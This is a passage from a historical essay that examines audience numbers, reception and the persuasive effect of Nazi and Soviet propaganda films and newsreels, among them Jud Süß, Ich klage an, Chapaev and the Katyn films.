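Comparing the two films does not isolate the effect of emotion, because anyone who wanted an evening out with their family had several reasons to choose *Jud Süß* besides its emotional content. It had a love story and some of the best-known actors in Germany, including Kristina Söderbaum and Heinrich George, while *Der ewige Jude* had a narrator. *Jud Süß* also came first and, by Bytwerk's account, had the support of the entire propaganda system. *Der ewige Jude* had special screenings and a friendly press too, but its publicity dwelt on scenes that took strong nerves to watch.

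Jason considers three explanations for the failure of *Der ewige Jude*: its weaknesses as a film, its release straight after *Jud Süß*, and the possibility that Germans already hated Jews so much that they no longer wanted to watch films about them. He finds it hard to choose among them, and the evidence does not rule any out. The third would mean that low ticket sales were a sign of successful propaganda.

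Other films of the period don't support the simple lesson either. *Triumph of the Will* appealed to pride and devotion but drew far fewer people than the propaganda hits. *Die Rothschilds* had a plot, a romance and a villain, but the SD reported that audiences found *Jud Süß* far stronger and more convincing. Weckel attributes the hits to the usual attractions of commercial cinema, namely stars, an entertaining story and high production values.

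A more basic flaw in the comparison is that both films are dishonest, so the difference in their sales cannot show whether an accurate film would have done better or worse. Even if twenty people watched *Jud Süß* for every one who watched *Der ewige Jude*, the second film may still have changed or hardened the views of a larger share of its viewers.

### *Ich klage an*

*Ich klage an* ("I Accuse") opened in August 1941 and made a very different appeal. Hanna Heyt, the young wife of a medical professor, develops multiple sclerosis. Her husband searches for a cure but cannot find one. Hanna dreads the last stages of the illness and asks a family friend, Dr Lang, to end her life, but he refuses. Her husband then gives her a fatal overdose, and she dies in his arms. At his trial he accuses the law of forcing incurable people to suffer. The film ends before the verdict, so the audience is left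 to decide whether he is guilty.

The director, Wolfgang Liebeneiner, asks viewers to pity Hanna and admire her husband, and he presents no out-group to hate. The film makes few factual claims, and much of what it claims is true. Multiple sclerosis was incurable, and German law did forbid killing a patient on request. The film deceives through its choice of case, because the story of a lucid woman who begs for release shows the audience nothing of the killing programme already under way. Since early 1940 the regime had been gassing patients from asylums and nursing homes, about 70,000 of them by the time the film opened. These patients had not asked to die, and officials lied to their families about the cause of death.

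A subplot moves the argument closer to the real policy. Dr Lang once saved a baby's life, and the child is now severely disabled and lives in an institution. When Lang sees the child, he changes his mind about Hanna's death. The subplot encourages viewers who have accepted the killing of a woman at her own request to accept the killing of a child who cannot make such a request.

According to older counts, about 15 million people had seen the film by early 1945. On 15 January 1942 the SD reported great interest in it and a mostly favourable response. The Catholic clergy rejected it almost entirely. Doctors tended to agree with it, the older ones with more reservations. Most people, according to the report, accepted in principle that someone with an incurable illness might have a quick death, but wanted safeguards, such as the consent of the patient or the family and a decision by several doctors.

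The film's appeal to sympathy may have persuaded these viewers, but the SD had no record of what they thought before they saw it, and Germans had been debating mercy killing since the 1920s. The conditions viewers attached also limited their approval to deaths like Hanna's. The regime was killing people in secret and without their consent, so agreeing with the film did not mean agreeing with the programme.

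The film's timing was also poor. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, denounced the killing of asylum patients in a sermon, and copies circulated widely. Hitler stopped the gassings on 24 August, five days before the premiere, although doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means. People who had heard about the sermon could see what the film was for. It probably did more to defend a policy that had already caused a scandal than to prepare Germans for one they knew nothing about.

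### Propaganda among the hits

The older attendance figures are unreliable. In *Begeisterte Zuschauer* ("Enthusiastic Audiences"), Garncarz (2021) set out to replace them with estimates for every film shown in German cinemas between 1933 and 1945. He had left the Nazi years out of a 1996 study because he thought the available data on films' success were inadequate. He writes in his preface that it took him nearly twenty years to think of ranking the films' success himself.

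In *Film Charts of the Nazi Era*, Garncarz and Muschol (2024) published the data and described the method, which the economic historian John Sedgwick had first developed for British cinemas of the 1930s. They took a representative sample of cinemas and listed everything each one showed. Every screening added to a film's score, and it added more if the cinema could attract a large audience or if the day and month were busy. They then converted the scores into ticket numbers. As a check, they compared the sample with surviving attendance figures.

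Just under 2,000 films sold a total of 7.6 billion tickets, an average of roughly 3.8 million each. Garncarz estimates that the biggest successes sold far more, with 37 million tickets for *Zirkus Renz*, a circus film, and 30 million for *Operette*, a musical set in Vienna. Neither is an overt propaganda film. Garncarz finds that audiences liked comedies and preferred films that had little to do with politics or everyday life.

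The figures of 37 million for *Zirkus Renz* and 20.3 million for *Jud Süß* come from different methods, so they can't be compared directly. Jason's ranking of *Jud Süß* as the sixth most popular film of the Third Reich can't be compared with them either. But propaganda could certainly be popular. Weckel lists several films that filled cinemas for weeks, including *Jud Süß*, *Ohm Krüger*, *Wunschkonzert* and *Die große Liebe*. Most of the propaganda hits came out during the war, when attendance was rising sharply for all films, and in her view most viewers watched them as entertainment.

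A sample of cinemas also misses a good deal of propaganda viewing. According to *The Eternal Jew (1940)*, from German History in Documents and Images, *Der ewige Jude* was unpopular in cinemas but was regularly shown at meetings of the Hitler Youth and other party organisations. Jason says that schools showed it too. In the occupied Netherlands, the authorities ordered every cinema to run it between August 1941 and April 1942. These screenings may explain why Weckel writes that millions saw the film, although it sold only about a million tickets. Many people at the meetings and in the classrooms had little choice about attending, so their attendance is not evidence of enthusiasm.

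### Showings to the SS and police

Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the police, admired *Jud Süß* and at the end of September 1940 ordered all his men to see it during the coming winter. According to the University of Delaware's *Süss the Jew*, the film became a staple of propaganda evenings for the SS and the Hitler Youth. Jason writes that all SS units and *Einsatzgruppen*, the mobile squads that shot Jews and others in eastern Europe, saw it before they deployed, and that the Germans also showed it to non-Jewish residents of places where they were rounding up Jews. He relies on a Holocaust education website for this and doesn't cite unit records, so "all" may be an overstatement.

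Himmler evidently believed the film would be useful, but no one knows whether it made his men more willing to kill. There is no known record of how units behaved with and without it, and if the men obeyed his order to see it, almost none were left for comparison. Its effect would also be hard to separate from the influence of their years of ideological training, their orders, and the comrades beside them who were doing the same.

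The most direct testimony comes from Stefan Baretzki, a former SS guard at Auschwitz. At his trial in Frankfurt in the 1960s, he said that the guards had watched films such as *Jud Süß* and *Ohm Krüger*, and that the prisoners suffered for it afterwards. His account is first-hand and specific, but he was on trial for murder and had a motive to say that propaganda had incited him.

One outbreak of violence did directly follow a screening. On 14 April 1941 the Belgian far-right group Volksverwering invited 1,500 guests to a cinema in Antwerp to see *Der ewige Jude*. Afterwards about 200 supporters of the group and of a Flemish nationalist party smashed the windows of Jewish shops, wrecked two synagogues and set them on fire. Benz writes that the film and a speech by the group's leader set off the pogrom, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. But the organisers had picked the audience, and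 nobody can separate the film's effect from that of the speech or of gathering so many extremists in one place. Even if every rioter had been in the cinema, about 1,300 guests saw the film and did not join in. The film seems to have triggered violence among people who needed little persuading.

### What audiences already believed

Benz reaches a similar conclusion about *Der ewige Jude* in Germany. He thinks it strengthened the views of committed Nazis, while people further from the party found it too obviously propaganda. Kershaw thought this kind of reinforcement explained the successes of Nazi propaganda in general. In "How Effective Was Nazi Propaganda?" he compared the regime's main themes with what Germans already thought about each, as Weckel explains.

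| Theme | What Germans already thought, according to Kershaw | How the propaganda fared |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred of enemies, above all the Marxist left | Many shared the hostility | Well |
| Trust in the leader | Many accepted the value of strong leadership | Well |
| Racial purity | Prejudice, with little knowledge to counter it | Less well than historians had often assumed |
| National community | Mixed views, with strong loyalties to class, church and region | Limited success |
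| Readiness for war and faith in victory | Most feared another war, and from 1942 more and more doubted that Germany could win | Almost total failure |

The entry on racial purity matters most for these films and is the least straightforward. Kershaw argued that antisemitism could prevail because of a "vacuum", in which few Germans had regular contact with Jews and nothing in their education opposed the prejudice. This would help explain why cinemagoers found Krauss's performances so genuine. Most people who watched *Jud Süß* lacked the knowledge to correct it, unlike the peasants on Vertov's train, who knew enough about horses to laugh at the badly shod ones.

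Yet Kershaw found mostly indifference and a lack of empathy among Germans, and did not think that antisemitic propaganda had made them enthusiastic about persecution. This is compatible with *Jud Süß* selling 20 million tickets, because people could enjoy the melodrama, accept its picture of Jews and then give the subject little further thought. His conclusion may need revision in light of later research on German attitudes to Jews and on how much people knew about the murders, which Weckel sets aside because she is interested in his method.

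*Ich klage an* fits the scheme reasonably well, because viewers with a firm religious objection to killing rejected it, while those without one were more open to its argument. The war theme fits better, since even the popular newsreels lost their audience's goodwill once the victories stopped.

Kershaw's account can become circular. If propaganda succeeded, a historian can always say that the audience must have been receptive, and if it failed, that the audience must have been resistant. Avoiding this requires a measure of what people believed before the propaganda reached them. Kershaw had reports on public opinion for some themes, but no surveys. Statistical studies of Nazi persuasion can do better by using signs of local antisemitism from before the regime.

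Reinforcement can also do harm. Weckel points out that, unlike users of other mass media, cinemagoers sit in a crowd of strangers who can hear one another. When someone in a Berlin cinema shouted for the expulsion of the Jews and nobody answered, everyone present learned something about what they could now say in public. A film might have had that effect without changing anyone's private opinion. The embassy in Paris also set a low standard for success. It claimed that its exhibition had led some French people to demand harsher measures against Jews, and was satisfied that most of the population had at least stayed neutral.

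## Soviet films and their audiences

In the 1920s, Soviet cinemagoers could choose between revolutionary films and Hollywood, so their ticket purchases are better evidence of taste than those of wartime Germans. *Battleship Potemkin*, which greatly impressed Goebbels, had 2.1 million viewers in its first year. Alexander Fedorov's *Soviet box office films of the 1920s* takes this figure from the papers of a party conference on cinema. The Soviet Union had about 147 million people at the time, so at most about one in seventy saw the film that year.

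*Potemkin* still comes sixth on Fedorov's list of 96 Soviet films from the decade, ahead of several well-known comedies.

| Film | Kind of film | Viewers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| *Miss Mend* | Adventure serial | 8.0 |
| *The Poet and the Tsar* | Costume drama about Pushkin | 4.7 |
| *The Bear's Wedding* | Melodrama | 4.0 |
| *Battleship Potemkin* | Revolutionary drama | 2.1 |
| *October* | Revolutionary drama | 1.8 |
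| *The Girl with a Box* | Comedy | 1.5 |
| *Storm over Asia* | Revolutionary drama | 1.2 |
| *The End of St Petersburg* | Revolutionary drama | 1.1 |

Most of these numbers are estimates. Fedorov had both attendance and takings for only one film, the love-triangle drama *Bed and Sofa*, and he used its ratio of viewers to roubles to estimate attendance for most of the others from their takings. He could not tell whether the figure for *Miss Mend*, which came out in several parts, covers one part or all. The list also leaves out some recognised hits, such as the science-fiction film *Aelita*, so *Potemkin*'s true rank was probably lower than sixth.

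Foreign films earned more than Soviet ones overall. In 1927 they took 18.7 million roubles against 11.8 million for Soviet films, according to *The Soviet Film Revolution*, an article from HSE, a Moscow university. *Potemkin* filled Moscow cinemas when it opened in January 1926. But von Geldern recounts in *KINO* that most of the city's cinemas dropped it at the height of its success for *The Thief of Bagdad* with Douglas Fairbanks, which Soviet audiences liked far more.

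The revenue gap exaggerates how much audiences preferred imports to Soviet films, because distributors had financial reasons to promote imports. The accounts that Fedorov reprints show that the German circus drama *Variété* cost the state distributor about 21,000 roubles and brought in 233,000. Eisenstein's *October*, made for the tenth anniversary of the revolution, cost 656,000 and earned back only 19 per cent of that.

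Audiences who chose adventure films or imports still encountered politics. In *Miss Mend*, a gang working for Western capitalists plans to attack the Soviet Union with deadly bacteria. *The Distribution, Censorship and Reception of German films in Soviet Russia* (Poljakowa, 2015) finds that censors examined all foreign films and had most of them re-edited to suit Soviet ideology. Millions of people may have taken in more propaganda from adventure films and imports than from Eisenstein's films, though nobody measured this.

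*Potemkin*'s fame, like that of *Triumph of the Will*, is a poor guide to its influence at home. The film did respectably in the Soviet Union, but most citizens never saw it.

### Questionnaires, coughs and heartbeats

Soviet officials and artists knew they didn't understand their audiences, and from the mid-1920s they set out to study them. In *Probing the Heart and Mind of the Viewer*, the historian Anna Toropova (2017) describes two kinds of research, one into who went to the cinema and theatre and what they liked, and the other into which parts of a film or play caused which reactions.

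For the first kind, researchers relied mainly on questionnaires. The Theatre Research Workshop, part of the state's political education committee, handed out tens of thousands of them in several cities. One organisation printed a sheet from which viewers could tear out an answer instead of writing one. The workshop scored each production by subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones and dividing by the number of questionnaires returned. If 600 of 1,000 people liked a film, 200 disliked it and the rest were neutral, it scored 0.4.

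The surveys found that workers preferred Soviet films while traders preferred foreign ones, and that young people liked adventure and stunts while older viewers liked drama. The first finding calls for some caution. It pleased the authorities, and a worker filling in a form from a Soviet political body may well have known which answer officials wanted.

Observers avoided that problem by watching what audiences did. At a children's theatre in Leningrad, they counted an average of 35 laughs in the first act of a comedy called *Twins*, 47 in the second and 42 in the third. They also noted talking and coughing among the children during the prologue and a scene that dramatised a political meeting. The theatre took this as a sign that those parts needed work.

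Other researchers wanted to measure viewers' bodily responses. Abram Gelmont, who ran a cinema laboratory at a Moscow teaching institute, built a viewing chair for children. Instruments on the child's chest and left arm recorded breathing and pulse, while the right hand tapped a device that showed any loss of motor control. In 1928, Eisenstein drew up plans to compare the bodily and mental effects of different kinds of montage. He also wanted to film spectators' faces in close-up and project the footage beside the film they had been watching. Toropova describes these as plans, so they don't show whether his theory of calculated shocks was right.

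The psychologist L. M. Skorodumov argued in 1931 that reaction times, heart rate and blood pressure did not show whether a viewer had drawn the right ideological conclusions from a film. He had political reasons for saying so, since the party now expected research to make films more effective, but he was right about the method. Measurements of a child in Gelmont's experiments could show excitement without showing whether the child was responding to the hero's cause or to the villain's horse.

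### What viewers understood

In the 1930s the research moved to the state film institute in Moscow (VGIK). Its psychologists, chiefly Petr Rudik, Olga Nikiforova and Nikolai Zhinkin, worked in more depth. Rudik and Nikiforova asked small groups of viewers to say what they were thinking and feeling as they watched, then interviewed them one by one. The team also analysed each film shot by shot, noting how many objects competed for attention and how the plot lines connected.

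Rudik's most striking result concerned *The Great Consoler* (1933), directed by the montage pioneer Lev Kuleshov. In the film, the American writer O. Henry is in prison, where he writes comforting stories that turn a fellow prisoner, the safecracker Jimmy Valentine, into a dashing hero. He gradually realizes that he should be exposing injustice. Kuleshov meant the film as an attack on art that consoles people when it should tell them the truth.

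According to Toropova, 78 per cent of the viewers in the study misunderstood the film. Thirty-nine per cent took the long Jimmy Valentine episode as part of the main story, though Kuleshov had intended it as a parody of O. Henry's fiction. Many became so absorbed in Valentine that they lost track of the theme, and they thought him a worthier hero than the weak-willed author. The film engaged their emotions, but it did so through the kind of consoling story it condemns.

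Nikiforova found a milder case in *Counterplan* (1932), a drama about Leningrad workers who set themselves a higher production target than the official one. Its hero is Babchenko, an ageing worker who drinks too much and needs the help of the collective. The film opens with the home life of a young couple, then introduces Babchenko with a lingering close-up of him downing vodka at breakfast. Most viewers at first expected a romance, and a high proportion thought Babchenko was a saboteur. The film's actual saboteur is an engineer. After several years of press campaigns and show trials about wreckers in industry, viewers may have been ready to suspect a worker who drank in the morning.

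She tested her explanation by cutting the first 25 shots and showing the new version to another group. No one in that group mistook the film for a romance or Babchenko for a saboteur. This comes fairly close to a controlled experiment, because she changed one part of a film and compared the results. But she selected the participants and did not assign them to the two versions at random. She measured their understanding of the plot, and it isn't known whether the clearer version made anyone more enthusiastic about production targets.

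From this work Nikiforova concluded that people watch a film in two stages. They first work out who the people are and what is at stake, and only then become emotionally engrossed in the story. If the first stage takes too much mental effort, they have little energy left for feeling. If she was right, the familiar contrast between emotion and information is misleading, because viewers need some information before they can feel what the film-maker wants. At this stage, a clear lie would work as well as true information.

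The psychologists advised directors to use a single plot line, an individual hero and fairly slow editing, and warned against rapid montage. By then the authorities wanted this too, but Toropova thinks it would be unfair to suspect the researchers of simply telling their employers what they wished to hear. Zhinkin had reached similar conclusions in the late 1920s, and Nikiforova criticised *Counterplan* and other films that officials were praising. Rudik's view of the audience was more clearly a product of the time. He dismissed the idea that each viewer interprets a film differently, and asked why a film should work any differently from a party resolution in *Pravda*, which conveyed the same thing to every reader.

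Both kinds of research ended for political reasons. Surveys of taste lost favour around 1930, when the party wanted to remake people and had little use for evidence that their preferences were fixed. VGIK's work lasted until a party decree of 1936 attacked "pedology", a science of childhood that relied heavily on psychological tests. The institute abolished its research sector in February 1937, and none of the three studied film audiences again. As a result, no comparable research exists on how people responded to the films of the Great Terror or the war.

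### *Chapaev*

By then Soviet cinema had found a kind of propaganda film that people wanted to see. *Chapaev* (1934) is about Vasily Chapaev, a real Red Army commander in the Civil War, and Furmanov, the political commissar the party sends to work with him. Chapaev is brave, funny and short-tempered. He distrusts Furmanov, breaks a stool in a rage and threatens to throw him out of the division. But he gradually learns discipline from Furmanov, and the two become friends. Chapaev then dies in battle.

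In *Cinema for the Millions*, Boris Shumiatskii (1935), the head of the film industry, attributed the film's success to its simplicity and what he called its "vital truth". Chapaev is politically illiterate and embarrassed about his lack of schooling. Some of the Red soldiers loot and others panic. Earlier films had shown White officers as drunken sadists, but here their colonel plays the *Moonlight Sonata* beautifully and commutes a death sentence to a flogging, which kills the man anyway. Shumiatskii thought a strong enemy made the Red victory look more impressive.

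*Chapaev* shows a person changing, which montage films had tended not to do. Viewers have only just met the victims on the Odessa Steps, but they spend an hour and a half with Chapaev and come to like him more for his faults. His faults also make the political lesson easier to accept, because the audience learns to trust the party's representative at the same pace as he does. One critic complained that the film didn't show enough of the party's influence. Shumiatskii replied that the critic had missed how the party actually taught men like Chapaev.

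The directors of *Chapaev*, Georgi and Sergei Vasiliev, who were not related, had made their reputation by re-editing foreign films to fit Soviet politics. While writing the script, they drew "charts of emotional effect" that predicted how the audience would react to each turn of the plot, according to *ČAPAEV*, the film festival Il Cinema Ritrovato's notes on the film. Colleagues made fun of the charts. According to the notes, audiences reacted exactly as the charts predicted, but the notes include no measurements, so this claim is best treated as an anecdote.

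The film was almost certainly popular. Big Soviet towns were still showing it at least once a month forty years later, and in Moscow it outsold the jazz musical *The Happy-Go-Lucky Fellows*. Its audiences had less choice than *Potemkin*'s, because imports had dwindled, the studios were finishing only a few dozen films a year, and the state was making hundreds of prints of this one. Stalin watched it 38 times in a single year, which presumably encouraged cinema managers to show it. But availability alone doesn't explain why, as Shumiatskii reports, people went back several times to hear a favourite song.

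*The Whole Country is Watching Chapaev*, a 1934 editorial in the party newspaper Pravda, said the film would fill an enormous gap in the class education of people under about 27, who could hardly remember the tsar's policemen and landowners. "The young stare the enemy in the face and hate him more strongly", the editorial declared, and this hatred would strengthen their love of the Soviet Union.

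So *Pravda* was counting on an audience that could not compare the film with its own memories. Older viewers could, and the paper took care to quote one of Chapaev's former soldiers, who said he found it exciting. It was unlikely to print a letter from a veteran who thought the film was nonsense. The directors had invented freely. The woman machine-gunner, who became one of the best-loved characters, does not appear in Furmanov's novel, on which they based the script. The "vital truth" that Shumiatskii admired depended on believable people and did not require accurate events.

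### Hatred of the enemy within

*Chapaev*'s enemies wear uniforms and march towards the camera, but other films of the 1930s taught audiences to look for enemies among their neighbours, workmates and relatives. In Fridrikh Ermler's *Peasants* (1934), the son of a kulak (the official label for a supposedly rich peasant) hides on a collective farm and murders his pregnant wife when she discovers who he is. In Ivan Pyriev's *Party Card* (1936), a woman learns that her husband, a seemingly devoted worker, is also a kulak's son and has stolen her party membership card for a foreign spy. Ermler's *The Great Citizen* (1938–39) turns the murder of the Leningrad party leader Sergei Kirov into a conspiracy by Stalin's former opponents.

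*The Great Citizen* and *Peasants* come closer than *Chapaev* to a pure case of strong emotion combined with false claims. *The Great Citizen* dramatised accusations from the Moscow show trials. The police had fabricated these accusations, and the defendants had confessed under pressure. The film's first part reached cinemas in early 1938, during a campaign in which the secret police shot nearly 700,000 people. *Peasants* appeared soon after a famine, caused largely by the state's grain seizures, had killed millions in the countryside. A viewer who believed the film could blame the famine on kulaks.

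Nobody knows how many viewers believed that Stalin's old comrades were spies. Anyone who doubted it had good reason to keep quiet, and by the time *The Great Citizen* appeared, VGIK's psychologists had stopped asking viewers what they thought. Officials could fill a hall and hear applause, but that showed only that the audience knew it was expected to applaud.

### *Rainbow* and *Zoya*

After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet film-makers had real German crimes to depict and did not need to invent them. Eisenstein's *Alexander Nevsky* (1938), in which medieval Russians defeat an army of German knights who throw children into a fire, had disappeared from cinemas when Stalin made his pact with Hitler in 1939. It returned as soon as the pact collapsed, and the German ministry similarly brought back its anti-Soviet films.

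Mark Donskoi's *Rainbow* (1944) takes place in an occupied Ukrainian village in winter. Olena, a partisan, has come home to have her baby, and the Germans arrest her and drive her barefoot through the snow. When a boy tries to bring her bread, a guard shoots him. After she gives birth, an officer threatens to kill the newborn unless she says where the partisans are. She refuses, he shoots the child, and later she too is killed.

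Donskoi combines sympathy and hatred much as Eisenstein did in the Odessa Steps sequence, and he also puts a mother and baby at the centre. But he gives the villagers names, homes and family quarrels, and he shows the occupation for long enough that viewers feel how it wears people down. He also shows the German commander's local mistress living in comfort, so that the audience can hate collaborators as well as invaders.

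The plot comes from a novel by Wanda Wasilewska, who reportedly drew on the case of Aleksandra Dreiman, a pregnant partisan whom the Germans killed near Moscow in late 1941. The facts of Dreiman's death are hard to separate from legend. But German forces did torture partisans, starve villages and kill children across the occupied territories, so the general picture was accurate even where particular scenes were invented.

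Lev Arnshtam's *Zoya* (1944) has a firmer basis in fact. Zoya Kosmodemyanskaya was an 18-year-old Muscovite whom the army sent behind German lines. The Germans caught her in the village of Petrishchevo, tortured her and hanged her on 29 November 1941. She did not give away her comrades. The film goes back over her childhood and schooldays, so viewers know her as a serious, affectionate girl before they see what happens to her.

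Soviet wartime accounts of Zoya left out that her unit had orders to burn down villages where Germans were quartered, in the middle of winter, with the inhabitants still living there. They also left out that some of the people of Petrishchevo hated her for it, and that one of them helped the Germans catch her. These facts don't make the torture less real, but omitting them is an example of what Garden calls special pleading.

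The wartime features can't show whether a false atrocity story could have roused audiences just as much, because their viewers already knew that the core of the story was true. About 27 million Soviet people died in the war, and millions of soldiers and refugees had seen burnt villages for themselves. The political scientist Merle Fainsod, who later interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union, said in the National Association of Educational Broadcasters' radio talk *People under communism; Loyalty of the Soviet people* that hatred of the Nazis had produced a genuine upsurge of national feeling. He thought the party was shrewd enough to stimulate and exploit it. If he was right, *Rainbow* largely reinforced what its audience already felt about events they had more evidence of than the director did.

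### What the refugees believed

The fullest record of what Soviet people thought of official ideas comes from those who left. In 1950 and 1951, a Harvard team funded by the US Air Force conducted 707 interviews with 331 former Soviet citizens, mostly in West Germany and Austria. According to the historian David Brandenberger's *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System Online* (2020), many had been prisoners of war or forced labourers in Germany, and some had collaborated with the Nazis. They had avoided being sent home after the war or had defected since.

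*A Scholars' Examination of the Soviet System*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that the 1956 book summarising the project described the refugees' "intense hatred" of the party and the people in power. They resented the collective farms more than anything except the police terror, and city people disliked the farms as peasants did. When interviewers asked what they would abolish, the refugees put the farms at the top of the list, together with the secret police and party controls.

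Yet they still accepted other parts of the official ideology. According to Fainsod, almost all wanted to keep free schools and medical care. They tended to agree that the state should own basic industry and transport, and that it should guarantee people work or support them if they had none. Brandenberger notes that many held socialist views on economic and social questions, and that only a small minority were hostile to everything Soviet.

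People may have believed the propaganda that matched their experience and rejected the rest. One refugee who had worked for years with youth groups said that "life contradicted official propaganda." Teenagers came to him with awkward questions because they had seen food shortages and the arrests of relatives. A film like *Peasants* could make viewers hate a fictional kulak but could not persuade a hungry collective farmer that the farm was prosperous.

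But self-interest explains the pattern just as well, since people benefited from free schools and clinics and suffered from collective farms and the police. A peasant could believe everything he was told about sabotage by kulaks and still want his land back. Somebody may favour free medicine because a doctor once treated his child, not because a film or newspaper changed his mind. The interviewers asked about whole lives spent among newspapers, schools, meetings and rumours, so their findings can't isolate the effect of cinema.

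The sample was also badly skewed, as Brandenberger's figures show.

- About 80 per cent had been arrested themselves or had a relative who had been.
- Only 6 per cent admitted to having been party members or candidates.
- Men outnumbered women by almost three to one, and townspeople outnumbered villagers by more than two to one.
- About 95 per cent were Slavs, compared with roughly three-quarters of the Soviet population.

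The interviewers took notes instead of making sound recordings and dictated the notes in English afterwards, so the transcripts are not the refugees' exact words. The economist Joseph Berliner, who worked on the project, later warned that the share of respondents who accepted the regime's norms was no basis for estimating the share of the Soviet population who did.

The bias weakens some findings more than others. One would expect people who had fled, and whose families had suffered arrest, to hate the secret police, so their answers on that subject are weak evidence of what those who stayed believed. Their support for state industry and free schools is stronger evidence, because they had so many reasons to reject anything Soviet. Such views were probably at least as common among people who had done well under the system.

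The witnesses disagreed about the young, whom *Pravda* had hoped to reach with *Chapaev*. A woman who had taught in Soviet schools for almost 25 years told Fainsod that Westerners exaggerated the power of indoctrination. She said children heard the official ideology day after day, and many got bored and turned to sport, books or technical hobbies. But most of the refugees thought that the bulk of Soviet youth would fight for the regime in a war, though they disagreed about whether the reason was propaganda, the chance of a career or fear of the police.

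### How separate the Soviet evidence is

The Soviet record is only partly independent of the Nazi record as a test of the claim that films persuade through emotion and that truth matters little. Nazi film-makers borrowed from *Potemkin*. Also, if the two records agree, this may be because censorship had similar effects in both countries, rather than because audiences everywhere respond to film in the same way.

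The Soviet evidence alone gives some support to the claim about emotion. Audiences responded better to a hero they cared about than to the montage films, and the directors of *Chapaev* planned from the start to evoke emotion. But VGIK's viewers could become deeply involved in a film and still miss its point, and no one measured whether any of these films persuaded their audiences.

The evidence for the part about truth is weaker still. The films about saboteurs, which invented conspiracies, would be the best place to look for it, but under the Terror nobody could safely call them false. Some of the refugees were able to compare what they had heard with something else once they were abroad, and they admitted to Fainsod that their eyes had not been opened until then. They may have wanted to please him, since he was an American. But if they meant it, they had believed the official picture because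 they could not check it, and its falsehood mattered to them a good deal once they could.

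## Newsreels, atrocity films and the limits of falsehood

Unlike the Soviet refugees, German cinemagoers could check some of their propaganda without leaving the country. During the war, the newsreels went from reporting victories to disguising defeats, while their viewers received letters from the front, heard about deaths and, before long, were bombed themselves.

Newsreels were compulsory in every cinema programme from October 1938. Weckel points out that people could choose their film but not the newsreel, so its audience was less self-selected than that of *Jud Süß*. After the war began, the Propaganda Ministry merged the four existing newsreels into one. Welch writes in *Third Reich Politics and Propaganda* that few Germans had known until then that the state controlled the newsreels, and that Goebbels kept this quiet because he thought they would be less effective if people knew.

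Army cameramen filmed the fighting at close range, and by May 1940 the newsreel ran for 40 minutes. The exiled critic Siegfried Kracauer calculated that speech took up less than a third of it, whereas American newsreels had commentary over 80 to 90 per cent of their shots. Tegel's *Third Reich newsreels* (2004) cites his figures to show how much the Germans relied on pictures, music and the noise of battle.

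An SD report from June 1940 described overflowing cinemas in many towns, where audiences watched the capture of Dunkirk breathlessly. They shouted "Heil" when Hitler appeared, then fell silent as he walked to the map table with his generals. Afterwards they discussed how tired he looked. But these reports contain distortions. Tegel writes that one recorded hostile comments about Jews during *Jud Süß*, and that the version Berlin circulated called these comments "demonstrations".

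Even if the June report is accurate, it doesn't show that lies work. The newsreels left out a great deal, but their main claim in 1940, that Germany was winning, was true.

### When viewers knew better

After the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the newsreels showed captured Soviet soldiers as brutes. In July the SD reported that cinemagoers were outraged by "these criminal types with their barbaric features". Over the next year many Germans met Russians who had come, mostly by force, to work in Germany, and soldiers on leave brought home a different opinion of the Red Army. According to Welch, the SD then reported that people were concluding that the bestial Russian of the propaganda "did not correspond to reality". Goebbels dropped the theme and presented the war as a fight against Bolshevism rather than the Russian people.

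Forecasts caused similar trouble. In October 1941 Hitler announced that the Soviet enemy was already broken. In December, Goebbels had to ask the public for warm clothes because the troops outside Moscow were still in summer uniform. He told his staff that people would say, "Look, we can see how Goebbels lies!" Although the appeal exposed an earlier falsehood, the public gave more than 67 million items by Goebbels's own count. This suggests that a government can lose credibility without immediately losing its power to mobilise people. In January, Goebbels noted in his diary that audiences were applauding the newsreel less.

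A much larger deception followed at Stalingrad. Soviet forces surrounded the German Sixth Army on 23 November 1942, but the German press did not report it, according to the German Propaganda Archive's *Stalingrad Press Coverage*. When the army surrendered in early February, the regime said it had fought to the last man, but about 90,000 soldiers had surrendered by Welch's figure, or 110,000 by Bytwerk's. A Soviet newsreel from that month, held by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), shows columns of prisoners and the interrogation of their commander, Friedrich Paulus. German cinemas would never have shown it, but more and more Germans were listening to foreign radio, despite heavy penalties.

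Yet a dishonest newsreel could still work that same month. On 18 February Goebbels asked a crowd in Berlin whether they wanted "total war", and they roared that they did. The crowd were reliable party members who had rehearsed, though Goebbels said he had invited a cross-section of the German people. He later boasted to Albert Speer that no audience in Germany had better political training. Cinemagoers could not tell who was in the hall. The SD reported that the newsreel of the speech made a deep impression and dispelled scepticism, even among rather reserved people, but by late May the SD was reporting the beginnings of a crisis of confidence.

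During 1943 people began waiting outside cinemas until the newsreel was over. Goebbels ordered the doors shut once it started, so anyone who wanted to see the feature had to sit through the newsreel too. Distrust was probably only one of their reasons for waiting. In an interview for the University of Wuppertal's *First Ufa newsreel in German cinema*, the historian Georg Eckert says that newsreels lost credibility faster as the defeats they presented as victories became more obvious. He also mentions that the programme could last 45 minutes and delayed the film people had come for. However, audiences in 1940 had put up with a newsreel nearly as long.

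Promises of revenge for the bombing were safe at first because nobody could disprove them. In June 1943 Goebbels promised that the hour of revenge would come, and the SD found that people in the bombed cities especially welcomed this. But every month without a new weapon made the promise look emptier. By the end of the year the SD had picked up a joke in which thieves steal two suitcases from a bombed-out Goebbels, one containing the revenge weapon and the other final victory. In early 1944 he told the media to stop using the word "retaliation". The first V1 flying bombs hit London that June and briefly raised morale, until people saw that the war was going on as before.

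### The Katyn films

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot thousands of captured Polish officers in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. German forces later occupied the area, and on 13 April 1943, ten weeks after the German defeat at Stalingrad, German radio announced the discovery of the graves. Two days later the Soviet government replied that the Germans had killed the men in 1941. Each government made a film to support its account.

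The Germans were right about who had killed the officers and when, but not about everything. They invented the claim that the killers were Jews, and they announced more than 10,000 bodies, although their own investigators dug up just over 4,000. *Niemiecka propaganda* ("German Propaganda"), from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), says they hoped to split the Allies. Filmportal's entry on the film *Im Wald von Katyn* ("In the Forest of Katyn") says the ministry also wanted to convince Poles that they were better off under German than Soviet rule.

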